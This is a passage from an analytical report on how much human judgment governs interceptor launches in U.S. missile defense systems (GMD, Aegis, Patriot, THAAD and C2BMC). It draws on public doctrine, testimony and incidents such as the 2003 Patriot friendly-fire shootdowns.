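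They argued in 2015 that this is too much to do well without advance warning. Intelligence that a country is moving or preparing a missile gives the official time to think before a launch. It also lets commanders send more radars toward the expected launch site, which can improve the track the official later uses to decide. The Sea-Based X-band Radar, for example, sits on a converted oil platform and can help GMD only if it is already in the right place.

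Such warning is hard to get from North Korea, which moves its launchers by road and hides them. Hensley and colleagues feared that budget cutters would see apparent duplication in several commands watching the same country and remove it, leaving the release authority dependent on a single channel. They wanted a warning team at Northern Command to bargain for satellite time, follow North Korean preparations, and make sure intelligence reached the people firing the interceptors once a missile was in the air.

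The case for bargaining is the strongest because commanders in Korea want the same satellites. The team would probably be less useful after a launch, when a radar can reveal more about the missile in two minutes than an analyst can. But an analyst could still provide information that radar can't, such as whether North Korea had announced a satellite launch or whether the rest of its forces were on alert.

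Warning can also prime an official to mistake a harmless launch for an attack. A good warning team would therefore have to report evidence against an attack as carefully as evidence for one.

The U.S. Army asks missile warning planners to choose between hearing of every event, with some false alarms, and having no false alarms but learning of some launches late or never. A false alarm does little harm when soldiers only have to put on protective gear, but far more when it leads to a GMD launch.

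If officials wrongly withhold release, a city could be destroyed. A statement at an April hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described today's homeland defense as a single layer of GMD interceptors, so there may be no other defense to stop the missile if officials refuse release. Most officials would probably grant release on fairly weak evidence once the track pointed at the United States. Human judgment would then make a difference mainly in unusual cases: a space launch, a test missile that is going to fall short, or a track that isn't real.

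### What training and flight tests can show

Soldiers qualify through a seven-week course that requires 90 percent on every written exam. They then certify in their own positions and as a crew, and outside examiners from the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command test each crew every six months, according to Breaking Defense. Crews spend most of the first four or five hours of a 12-hour shift on simulated attacks. They run these in the operational control rooms, where they can switch back to the real system within seconds.

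The simulations seem to be deliberately difficult. *Alaska Army Guard Forges Mission Success Through Resilience* (LaCount, 2025) quotes a senior tactical director at Fort Greely as saying that the crews train "almost exclusively in off-nominal situations" because they expect something to go wrong. This should prepare them to cope with a failed radar or a lost control room, but it is less clear how often they practice judging that an apparent attack is a false alarm. *SMDC's Arctic Missile Defenders prove readiness in no-fail mission* (Nevins, 2025) describes an evaluation of the Fort Greely battalion that February, but most of the detail concerns the military police who guard the site, and the article gives no results for the fire direction crew.

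Flight tests check whether the equipment works. In the first successful intercept, in 1999, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to its target, and the kill vehicle completed the intercept. The test did not use the program's own sensors, battle management or command system, as CSIS notes, so it could provide no evidence about a release decision.

More recent tests have used the real sensors. In 2025 the new Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska tracked a target representing an ICBM for the first time, and the Space Force accepted the radar for operations that December. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, cites the radar's ability to track a group of objects and report them to C2BMC, the network that links the sensors, but reserved its fuller assessment for a classified report. A radar that better distinguishes warheads from decoys should save interceptors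 and make the software's proposals more reliable, but the release authority can't learn from it what the other country intended.

Even a full intercept test with the regular crews at their consoles would not test the hardest part of the decision, which is judging whether the country is under attack, because the United States launches the target itself. The simulator could test this better because the crews can reprogram its scenarios. Trainers could insert satellite launches and false tracks without notice, include the officials who grant release, and count how often they granted it. If the Army runs such trials, it doesn't publish the results.

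## Aegis: firing rules the crew writes in advance

The official who releases GMD's interceptors decides after an attack has begun, but an Aegis crew can make much of its decision months earlier by writing rules that tell the ship's computers which tracks to attack and how far to proceed without human action. The Navy calls these rules doctrine statements, and together they form the ship's weapons doctrine. Weapons doctrine covers much more than firing doctrine, which is the rule for how many interceptors to use on a target.

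Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who then ran the Aegis missile defense program, said in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* in 2021 that the crew sets the parameters ahead of time and the system behaves accordingly. A Navy specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, likewise describes people inserting doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats.

Each statement is an if-then rule. A computer called Command and Decision compares every track with the rule's conditions, such as speed, altitude, bearing and identity. If a track meets all of them, the computer takes the action the rule specifies.

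### One rule and two tracks

Suppose a destroyer's crew expects cruise missiles from a coast to the east. The crew writes a rule to fire two missiles, without waiting for an order, at any track that meets six conditions. The numbers are invented.

| Property | The rule requires | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 450 knots | 540 knots | 500 knots |
| Altitude | Below 200 feet | 20 feet | 8,000 feet |
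| Bearing from the ship | 030 to 120 degrees | 075 degrees | 080 degrees |
| Distance | Under 12 nautical miles | 11 nautical miles | 11 nautical miles |
| Course | Will pass within 1 nautical mile of the ship | Yes | Yes |
| Identity | Hostile or unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Result | | Software fires | Software does not fire |

Track 1 is a cruise missile, and Track 2 is an American jet with a broken transponder. Only the jet's altitude keeps Aegis from engaging it. A second, more cautious rule might apply to the jet and recommend an engagement, leaving the decision to the crew.

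If the same jet returned at 150 feet, it would meet all six conditions and the software would fire at it. The crew could prevent this by excluding the bearings that friendly pilots return on, but a missile from that direction would no longer trigger automatic fire.

The identity condition may itself be met automatically. Druggan notes that Aegis crews also write doctrine for identifying tracks, so one rule could label a track hostile and another could fire at it without anyone examining either step.

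### From manual to Auto-Special

Each statement also sets how much the software may do. Druggan lists four modes: manual, semi-auto, auto and auto special.

| Mode | What the software does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target and supports the crew's calculations | Choose the target, work through the firing solution and press the button |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the firing solution | Decide to engage and command the launch |
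| Auto SM, or "auto" | Completes nearly every step before launch | Normally give the final command |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the rule | Enable firing beforehand, then watch and intervene if necessary |

Descriptions of the third mode differ. According to one, a person must always act before a missile launches under Auto SM. Druggan says that in auto the system "in some cases can push the button". Both could be right if the crew can choose whether a person takes the last step, and Druggan mentions such a choice.

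Crews can combine modes, for example by using Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles. Describing a ship as "in automatic" therefore means little without specifying which tracks the mode applies to.

In a demonstration at the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, a crew took well under a minute to fire at a simulated target in manual mode. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds.

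All four modes depend on a physical key. In its safe position, the key keeps voltage from reaching the launch circuits, so no software command can fire a weapon. The switches in Safeguard's missile cells blocked voltage in much the same way. Druggan calls the key the fire integrity switch; it is also called the Fire Inhibit Switch.

During the demonstration, the tactical action officer, who leads the watch in the ship's combat information center, kept the key in the safe position until a target appeared. The officer turned the key to let Auto-Special fire, then turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. Used this way, even the most automatic mode comes close to having the crew approve a single shot. If the officer left the key live all night, the same mode would apply to whatever flew into range.

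The crew can also order a missile to destroy itself in flight, as happened in one of the simulated Auto-Special shots. That takes a few seconds, a large part of the flight when the target is already close to the ship.

### The captain's control

Only the ship's commanding officer may activate weapons doctrine, though he or she can delegate that power to the tactical action officer in written orders. Druggan says the commanding officer remains accountable for any weapon that leaves the ship.

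Months before a deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors starts drafting rules for the threats and waters it expects, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew tests the rules with firing disabled to see whether anything in the area would trigger them in peacetime. Captains generally leave weapons doctrine inactive unless they expect a fight, because the crew can activate a tested package of rules in seconds. For a very large raid, the crew can activate several packages with one button.

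Giving one officer this much authority is a safeguard only if that officer understands what is happening. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American jets over the Red Sea and shot one down. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the returning jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as unknown contacts despite "multiple data points" that should have identified them. Investigators concluded that the captain had low situational awareness and that the team could not help restore it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

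The Navy's list of causes, quoted by the defense publication Janes, includes a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", which presumably means that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough. These failures of judgment and communication matter in every mode, because a captain who misreads the situation can wrongly turn the key for an automatic rule as well as for a single shot.

### Defending the ship and defending a region

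The Navy designed Aegis to protect aircraft carriers from large raids of Soviet cruise missiles. A cruise missile that skims the waves is hard to stop because the curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is close. A standard approximation gives the distance at which the radar can first see it:

**d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)**

Here d is the distance in kilometers, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in meters. A radar 15 meters above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 meters from about 25 kilometers away.

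Suppose the crew wants to hit the missile 8 kilometers from the ship, tracking takes five seconds, and the interceptor needs ten seconds to get there. A subsonic missile flying at 280 meters per second then leaves the crew about 46 seconds to decide, while a supersonic one flying at 800 meters per second leaves about six.

Many officers would need more than six seconds. Calfee and Rowe (2004) interviewed five specialists and then modeled the 11-person air defense team of an Aegis cruiser in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*. In the model, aggressive decision-makers take up to 10 seconds and cautious ones up to 30, with times spread evenly below those limits. On these figures, an aggressive officer would meet a six-second deadline 60 percent of the time and a cautious one 20 percent.

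The crew has less need of automatic fire when using the SM-3 for regional ballistic missile defense, because it has more time to decide (140 seconds in the earlier example). The captain also has less authority to switch automatic fire on, since the decision may belong to a distant commander unless the missile threatens the ship itself.

The target and the time left are what matter, though, not whether the missile is ballistic. The Missile Defense Agency assigns a different interceptor, the SM-6, to short-range ballistic missiles in their terminal phase. Some ballistic missiles are built to hit ships, and a captain facing one has the right to defend the ship and very little time to do so, much as with a cruise missile.

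A single ship may have to handle air defense and ballistic missile defense at once. Older Aegis ships used a separate computer program for each and had to switch between them, as Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which builds the system, explained in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*. A version called Baseline 9 combined the programs, with a planning tool that divides the radar's effort between the two missions. On such a ship, a captain could plausibly have Auto-Special active against cruise missiles while an SM-3 shot waited for permission from ashore.

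### Which mission the public statements describe

Public statements about automatic fire seldom separate these missions. Druggan's four modes describe Aegis weapons doctrine in general. Work links the automatic mode to large air or missile raids. In discussing how software pairs weapons with fast targets, Calabrese said that Aegis could theoretically run fully autonomously and that there is "no time for the operator to be in the loop", but these remarks were not about the SM-3 in particular.

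In *The shield of the fleet*, a Navy article, Watermolen (2025) writes that Aegis cuts the time from detection to engagement to seconds and that its targets include ballistic missiles. Operators still select the weapon in this account, while software calculates the timing and the intercept point. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Aegis among weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions, but does not name a mission.

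These statements don't settle whether a ship may launch an SM-3 without a human command. The evidence for automatic fire is much stronger for ship self-defense, which the Navy built these modes for.

### Aegis Ashore

Aegis Ashore puts the ship's radar, computers and launchers on land. The two operational sites, at Deveselu in Romania and Redzikowo in Poland, can each hold up to 24 SM-3s, according to CSIS's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense*. A third site in Hawaii is for testing.

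The officer in charge at Deveselu, Romania, has the same rank as a destroyer's captain but a much narrower job. Druggan said in 2021 that about 33 sailors served there at a time, in three watches of about 11. A destroyer has about 300 people because it also hunts submarines, launches helicopters and defends itself. The Deveselu crew has no shipboard self-defense weapons to operate, so the strongest reason for Auto-Special, a cruise missile seconds from the hull, mostly doesn't apply there.

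The local commander also has less freedom than a captain at sea. The Romanian site is meant to stop missiles from Southwest Asia, which would mostly be aimed at other countries, so self-defense would rarely justify a shot. In the 2011 plan that Williams describes, the American combatant commander had operational control and could delegate it to the Navy's commander in the region. The area air defense commander would take tactical control when needed. The chain of command was to be all American at first, and relations with NATO were left unsettled. By 2021 the Romanian site was under NATO control.

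Because planners know exactly where the site is and roughly where the missiles would come from, they can work out its engagements in much more detail than a crew can for a moving ship. But the rules they prepare reflect alliance policy more than the judgment of the officer on site.

### Can the authors of a rule foresee enough?

The main advantage of doctrine statements, as with other settings chosen in advance, is that the crew has time to argue about a rule, test it and change it. Nobody can do that six seconds before a launch. Software also doesn't lose track of an aircraft during a gun battle, as a distracted crew might. According to Work, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 because its commanders were overloaded, and better automation might have prevented it.

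The objection to writing firing rules in advance is that nobody can foresee every case, and the Navy has encountered conditions it had not foreseen. In October 2016, American warships came under missile fire in the Red Sea. According to the Navy's surface warfare development center, quoted in Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, the Navy's best knowledge until then of how the environment affected its systems had come from simulations and from exercises in easier conditions off Virginia and Southern California. Afterward, the center updated the doctrines for Aegis and its radar to allow for effects that nobody had previously observed in a live engagement of this kind.

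These effects can be large. Filipoff reports that across 20 exercises, the distance at which the Aegis radar established a firm track varied by as much as a factor of three to four. If bad conditions only halved the 25 kilometers in the earlier example, the crew would have one second instead of 46 to decide on the subsonic missile. A sound rule can fail in such waters because the radar establishes a firm track too late.

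Rules can also interact. Ten statements that a crew can switch on or off separately allow 1,024 combinations, far more than the crew could rehearse. Testing the statements in fixed packages makes this manageable, provided that nobody creates a new combination during a battle.

Aegis crews can rewrite their firing rules for each deployment, but they can't redesign the radar or the algorithms that supply the rules with tracks. Druggan says engineers already use artificial intelligence on archived test data to improve the algorithms that pick out warheads. A captain's rule about warheads would depend on that work. Aegis therefore only partly fits the argument by Americans for Responsible Innovation that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service.

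Calfee and Rowe consider it dangerous to automate air defense fully because geography, weather and tactics vary so widely. Their warning applies less to a narrow rule. Few friendly aircraft fly just above the waves at 540 knots straight toward a warship, so a captain who authorizes fire at anything that does has made a real judgment about a small class of objects. Authorizing fire at every unidentified aircraft within 12 miles involves much less judgment. Even a very precise rule for firing the SM-3 can describe only the target missile's path, and it leaves open the political choice of whether to let that missile pass.

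## Patriot and THAAD: semi-automatic and automatic fire

A Patriot crew mostly works with firing logic that engineers wrote, whereas an Aegis crew can write a separate rule for each kind of target it expects. The Patriot crew's main choice is between semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must give the command to fire, and automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Operators see much the same list of targets in both modes, so anyone who gives the battery an order has to know which mode is on. In April 2003, a Patriot missile killed an American pilot after an officer gave an order, apparently without knowing or remembering which mode was on.

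### The control station and its crew

A Patriot crew controls the battery from a truck-mounted shelter, the engagement control station. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), nobody works at the radar or the launchers during an air battle. In the shelter, an officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles, and a third soldier runs communications. One console operator starts and monitors engagements while the other makes sure the battery doesn't fire at friendly aircraft. In Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004), a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, and the officer's assistant fires the missile.

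Each launcher has a key switch. Once the crew turns it to "remote", the control station controls the launcher, and the crew has one minute to get at least 90 meters away. This is probably the kind of key General Caine described in his account of Al Udeid.

Several batteries belong to a battalion, which has its own similar shelter. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a manual chapter from 2000, a tactical director and an assistant work there. The battalion's computer combines the tracks from up to six batteries and picks the battery best placed to fire. The director settles identification conflicts that the computer can't resolve. Directors at battalion and brigade discuss identification on one voice circuit, and their assistants discuss engagements on another. The separate circuits keep a long argument about a target's identity from blocking firing orders, but an assistant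 could pass on an order without hearing the doubts.

When the battalion directs a shot in semi-automatic mode, an assistant there selects the target and sends a command to the battery. An alert appears at the battery, where another assistant acknowledges it and presses the engage button. In automatic mode, the battalion's computer can start the engagement without anyone at either level pressing anything, provided that the battery is also in automatic mode and under centralized control.

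### From track to launch in each mode

The software performs nearly the same tasks in both modes. The 1987 version identifies aircraft by adding points for friendly behavior, such as keeping to a safe corridor, and subtracting them for hostile behavior, such as entering a prohibited area. Planners choose among three sets of point values, for peacetime, rising tension and war. The Army preferred automatic identification even when a higher headquarters had authority over identification. An operator who approves a shot in semi-automatic mode may therefore be relying on an identification that no person has checked.

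| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | Software, unless an operator changes the label | The same |
| Check the weapons control status | Software | The same |
| Find which assets the target threatens, and rank it | Software | The same |
| Show a countdown | Time until a launch has a good chance of success | Time until the software fires |
| Save missiles for important targets | The operator must apply the limit | Software applies a preset limit |
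| Launch | An operator presses the engage button for each target | Software fires |
| If nobody acts | No launch | Launch |

Planners could also set a review period of up to 30 seconds, during which a target stayed on the operators' list before the software fired at it. If they set it to zero, operators could still veto an engagement but had no guaranteed time to do so. A 30-second period would take up more than half of the 55 seconds in the earlier Patriot example, and sometimes there is too little time to provide one. In the first friendly-fire shootdown of 2003, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). John Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, and MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.

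An operator can stop an automatic engagement by relabeling the target as friendly or by ordering the system not to fire at it. After launch, the operator can still abort the missile. In the 1987 version, the operator could also destroy every missile in flight by switching off the radar, but the battery would then lose all its tracks, a very large sacrifice to save one aircraft during a raid.

### Why missiles and aircraft get different modes

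The U.S. Army's 1997 manual *FM 44 85 Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* tells units to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode because operators have very little time to decide once the software has classified a target as a missile. The instruction doesn't cover aircraft, so a crew can leave automatic mode on for missiles and still approve each shot at an aircraft.

Aircraft are slower than ballistic missiles, and many of them are friendly. If an operator waits ten more seconds before firing on an aircraft, the pilot may answer a transponder query or turn away. The same wait will seldom reveal anything useful about a real ballistic missile, but it may help expose a false track, which may disappear or move in a way that no missile could.

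Bertuccelli's rough estimates suggest that a crew could often approve a shot at a single missile that it detected early. Detecting a launch takes about 20 seconds, verifying and identifying it takes the crew 10 to 60 seconds, and selecting a launcher and loading the missile's data takes another 20. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, while one short-range Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud, flew for three to four minutes. Automatic mode is easier to justify when the battery detects the missile late or many missiles arrive together. Hawley, a critic of how the Army used automatic mode, accepts it for large raids, in which operators who insisted on checking everything could be overwhelmed.

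Crews may also prefer automatic mode because one of the two possible mistakes is much deadlier than the other. Bertuccelli suggests that a missed missile could kill thousands, whereas a mistaken shot at an aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill two, firing saves lives on average even when the chance that the target is a missile is only 0.2 percent. But most conventional missiles kill far fewer people. If the expected toll is five, the chance has to be at least 29 percent. A crew that expects chemical warheads can therefore reasonably fire on evidence that would be too weak if it expected conventional ones.

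### The logic inherited from Safeguard

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Hawley worked on studies for Patriot's development. He recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an engineer at the main contractor told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, the nuclear-armed missile defense of the 1970s. This rests on one remembered conversation, but the two are clearly similar, since Safeguard's computer also ran most of the battle once people had released the weapons.

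That suited Safeguard, which would have fought at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted very large risks. But Patriot fires into airspace that friendly pilots also use. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly. He also objects that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few "decision leverage points", places where they can influence the software during an engagement.

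The 1987 manual lists more controls than this criticism suggests, including protected areas, asset priorities and the review period. But most of them apply to whole areas or groups of targets, and staffs usually set them before the battle. An operator who doubts one track must select it and intervene before the countdown ends. A better design might fire automatically at clear threats and refer doubtful tracks to the operator.

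Hawley writes that when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. Developers had included the mode because Safeguard's logic was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Yet by February 1987 the Army called automatic the "preferred engagement mode", because it expected future wars to be very intense. The guidance may have changed within three years, or the Army may have had one rule for ordinary use and another for a major war. Either way, the Army had endorsed automatic fire in writing before it first used Patriot against a ballistic missile.

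Combat in 1991 made automatic fire normal practice. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles, and the Army came away very confident, although outside experts disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that the software misidentified friendly aircraft, leading to near misses. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but the people who developed the system and its training did not act on it. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. Later tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training did not include this information.

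Hawley has an interest in showing that his early warning was right, but the Army's own inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns supports his account. According to Hawley, it concluded that Patriot was too deadly a system for crews with such limited training.

### How an order to get ready became an order to fire

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles, and two destroyed friendly jets, killing three airmen. That is an error rate of 18 percent, but 11 engagements are too few to reliably predict how often Patriot would make such mistakes in another war.

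The first jet was a British Tornado, which the software had classified as an antiradiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Afterward, commanders wanted each target checked again before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby but stayed in automatic mode. The software could still select a target, but it could not fire until a launcher returned to ready status.

Hawley describes what happened next, on April 2:

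1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director wanted only to prepare for a possible shot.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor, a PAC-3, switched on its own seeker near the expected target. There was no ballistic missile, but the seeker found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and the interceptor destroyed it.

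On this account, nobody deliberately decided to fire. The director approved a change in the launchers' status, and because the batteries were in automatic mode, they fired. According to Hawley, the director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

Standby prevented launches only until someone needed the launchers. Changing their status to "ready" was a sensible precaution against a real missile, but it also removed the last barrier to firing, even though the word suggests that another decision is still to come. The fire inhibit switch on an Aegis ship works in a similar way, but the officer who turns it in Auto-Special mode should know that a missile may launch at once.

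Semi-automatic mode would have left that decision to the crew. The batteries could have brought their launchers to ready and waited for someone to press the engage button. An order not to engage that particular track would also have prevented automatic fire on it, without changing the mode for other missiles. Neither measure would necessarily have saved the pilot, because the crew still had what looked like a ballistic missile on its screens and might have fired deliberately. But either would have given someone a little more time to question the track.

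The Army's board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. If the interceptor flew for about 20 seconds, as in the earlier example, the director had that long to notice an unexpected launch, doubt the track and order the crew to abort. Some officers might have managed it, but a safeguard that depends on such a quick recovery is a poor one.

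### Moving the authority upward

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, took away the units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. A battery could engage only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the American doctrine that commanders always have the right to defend their units.

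Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such a request. If the request and the reply each took 20 seconds, only 15 of the 55 seconds in the Patriot example would remain for the decision. With less than ten seconds available, as in the Tornado case, asking would be pointless. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the units, so the new rule was never tested against one. It did protect friendly pilots, who by then were probably in more danger from Patriot than the troops on the ground were from Iraqi missiles. Against an enemy with many missiles left, the same rule could have been disastrous.

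Hawley wrote in January 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force kept the authority for all Patriot shots. That may no longer be true. American joint doctrine from the same year describes a looser arrangement, in which commanders typically let firing units decide whether to engage ballistic missiles but keep decisions about aircraft at a higher level. Caine's account of Al Udeid suggests that the crews there could fire on their own authority in June 2025, since he describes a young tactical director as solely responsible for the base's defense. He did not say which mode they used. Commanders can set different rules for each theater, and some details are secret, including appendices to ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), a manual shared by the American services, that are available only on a classified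 network.

The Army also added oversight to the chain of decisions and began training crews on incidents like those of 2003. Trainees now learn to question the system's classification of a track. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had recommended moving Patriot away from full automation and toward a "man-in-the-loop" approach.

In 2006 the Army tested new software together with a larger command post, modeled partly on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, because two people in a van were thought to be no longer able to manage engagements alone. Mistaken shots at friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common in the test. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the new software than the existing standard provided. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially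 when events departed from the script, and that training had not become much longer. The Army had accepted that the software could be wrong but had not given crews much more practice in catching its mistakes.

### What is known about THAAD

A THAAD battery has about 90 soldiers, six launchers, 48 interceptors, a radar and a fire control unit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) System* (2026). The fullest public description of its fire control is the U.S. Army's *Theater High Altitude Area Defense System*, a manual chapter from 2000. The chapter predates the first operational battery and may be wrong about some details of today's equipment.

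In that design, operators work at two identical workstations in a truck-mounted shelter, and a second shelter handles communications. A battery normally has two such pairs, so one can take over if the other fails. The launchers can be far from the shelters. The U.S. Army's *Guam Air Defenders deploy first THAAD remote launch capability* describes how soldiers put a launcher on the island of Rota and linked it to the fire control center on Guam.

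The radar classifies an object and uses its predicted impact point to determine whether it is a threat. The fire control software then calculates which assets are in danger and how many chances there are to shoot. It assigns launchers and interceptors, schedules the launches and sends the fire command. Where time allows, it uses shoot-look-shoot, assessing the result of one shot before firing another. After a clear miss, it re-engages immediately. If the result is uncertain, it identifies the target again and repeats the assessment.

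The Army's account of this sequence includes no step at which an operator authorizes a launch and no mention of semi-automatic or automatic modes. The omission is only weak evidence that no such step exists, because the chapter mainly describes equipment. The Army's later "engage hold" order, which keeps a system in automatic mode from firing at one target, applies to THAAD as well as Patriot, so THAAD presumably has an automatic mode. Public descriptions do not specify which mode crews normally use, whether they are guaranteed a review period, or whether one approval also covers the second interceptor.

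THAAD intercepts its targets at such high altitude that a false track in automatic mode would be more likely to waste interceptors than to kill people. But a battery has only 48 interceptors, so a few wasted salvos could leave the defended area exposed later in the same attack.

*Force-Projection Operations*, a chapter of an older Patriot manual, describes how the Army can combine Patriot units and a THAAD battery in one task force. THAAD can also exchange target cues with Aegis and other regional sensors, according to DOT&E's fiscal year 2019 report *Terminal High-Altitude Area Defense (THAAD)*. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command reports that soldiers in South Korea tested how well THAAD and Patriot work together, and that THAAD's radar tracks targets farther away than Patriot's does. IBCS is meant to replace the command posts of both THAAD and Patriot, according to DVIDS, the U.S. military's media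 service.

Coordination with THAAD can make Patriot's automatic mode harder to manage. Suppose THAAD tries to hit a missile 60 seconds before impact, and Patriot must launch at least 35 seconds before impact to give the defense a second chance. A commander could order Patriot to hold its fire while THAAD shoots, because Patriot's software might otherwise fire at a missile that THAAD was about to destroy. If THAAD missed, people would have 25 seconds to recognize the miss and lift the order.

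## Firing on another unit's sensor data: C2BMC and remote engagement

A Patriot crew waiting to learn whether THAAD has missed may need data from outside its battery, because the target can be beyond its radar's range. The C2BMC network carries such data between weapon systems and headquarters. It also lets a unit fire at a missile its own radar hasn't detected, so a crew may have to approve a shot based on a track it can't check.

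### What C2BMC does and does not do

Several sensors usually report the same missile, each with slightly different measurements. C2BMC determines which reports belong to one object and combines them into a "system track", which includes an estimate of what the object is. According to the U.S. Army, commanders see these tracks on a shared map. They also see which areas each weapon system covers, which missiles its interceptors could reach and how much time is left in its engagement window. For example, a commander might see that a destroyer has 40 seconds left to fire while a THAAD battery's window has not yet opened.

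C2BMC directly controls some radars. Sensor managers use its workstations to run the forward-based AN/TPY-2 radars, and C2BMC also directs the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, according to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*.

Before a conflict, staffs use C2BMC's planning software to look for gaps and overlaps in coverage and to prepare alternatives, such as a plan in case a radar is lost. The U.S. Army concedes that the commands may not all use this software in the same way or keep it synchronized with their other planning systems. Two neighboring commands could therefore enter a battle with plans that don't match.

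C2BMC only supplies tracks and does not fire weapons, despite the words "command and control" in its name. The fire control system of Aegis, GMD, THAAD or Patriot launches the interceptor. Saying that C2BMC launches it misplaces the decision and overlooks the people responsible for it. But if a C2BMC track is wrong, a unit relying entirely on that track will aim at the wrong point.

### Four ways to use sensor data

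A unit can use another sensor's data merely to find the target sooner, or it can rely on that data for the whole engagement.

| Type of engagement | First detection | Track used for launch | Who launches | Guidance before the interceptor's own seeker takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The firing unit's radar | The firing unit's radar | The firing unit | The firing unit, using its own radar |
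| Cued | Another sensor | The firing unit's radar | The firing unit | The firing unit, using its own radar |
| Launch on remote | Another sensor | Another sensor | The firing unit | The firing unit, using remote data until its own radar finds the target |
| Engage on remote | Another sensor | Another sensor | The firing unit | The firing unit, using remote data throughout |

In a cued engagement, the crew uses the other sensor's data only to point the ship's radar, and waits for that radar to track the target before firing. In launch on remote, the crew fires before the ship's radar picks up the target. In engage on remote, the ship's radar may never detect the target.

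Receiving a track from elsewhere changes how much the person with engagement authority can verify. It doesn't by itself change who holds that authority, because the firing unit launches in all four cases.

### How a forward radar enlarges the window

A simplified example shows what remote data adds. Suppose a missile flies straight toward a ship at 3 kilometers per second, and the ship's interceptor flies at the same speed. Ignoring altitude and the curve of the Earth, the farthest point at which they can meet is:

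**x = vᵢ × (D − vₘ × τ) / (vᵢ + vₘ)**

Here x is the distance from the ship to the intercept, vᵢ is the interceptor's speed, and vₘ is the missile's speed. D is the missile's distance from the ship when a sensor first detects it, and τ is the delay between detection and launch.

If the ship's radar detects the missile at 600 kilometers and the crew fires 60 seconds later, the intercept happens 210 kilometers from the ship. If a forward radar detects the missile 1,500 kilometers from the ship, the same delay allows an intercept at 660 kilometers.

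The table also assumes that a cue cuts the delay to 40 seconds, because the ship's radar doesn't have to search, and that in launch on remote the ship's radar must track the target for the last 20 seconds before intercept. It further assumes that the interceptor can fly at most 700 kilometers and that an intercept closer than 150 kilometers is too late. The last column gives the width of the strip that the ship can protect against missiles on parallel paths, if it must hit each missile before the missile passes the ship and the forward radar covers the whole strip.

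| Type of engagement | Farthest intercept | Engagement window | Width of protected strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 210 km | 40 seconds | 650 km |
| Cued | 240 km | 60 seconds | 720 km |
| Launch on remote | 540 km | 260 seconds | 1,190 km |
| Engage on remote | 660 km | 340 seconds | 1,400 km |

Most of the gain comes from launch on remote, which lets the crew fire without waiting for the ship's own radar. Engage on remote adds less here, but it removes the ship's radar as a limit altogether, so the width of the strip depends on how far the interceptor can fly.

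Actual gains depend on where the ship and the radar are, but the example is plausible. The Missile Defense Agency's *Flight Test Mission (FTM)-20 Fact Sheet* (2013) reports that linked sensors tripled Aegis's original design intercept range in a 2011 test.

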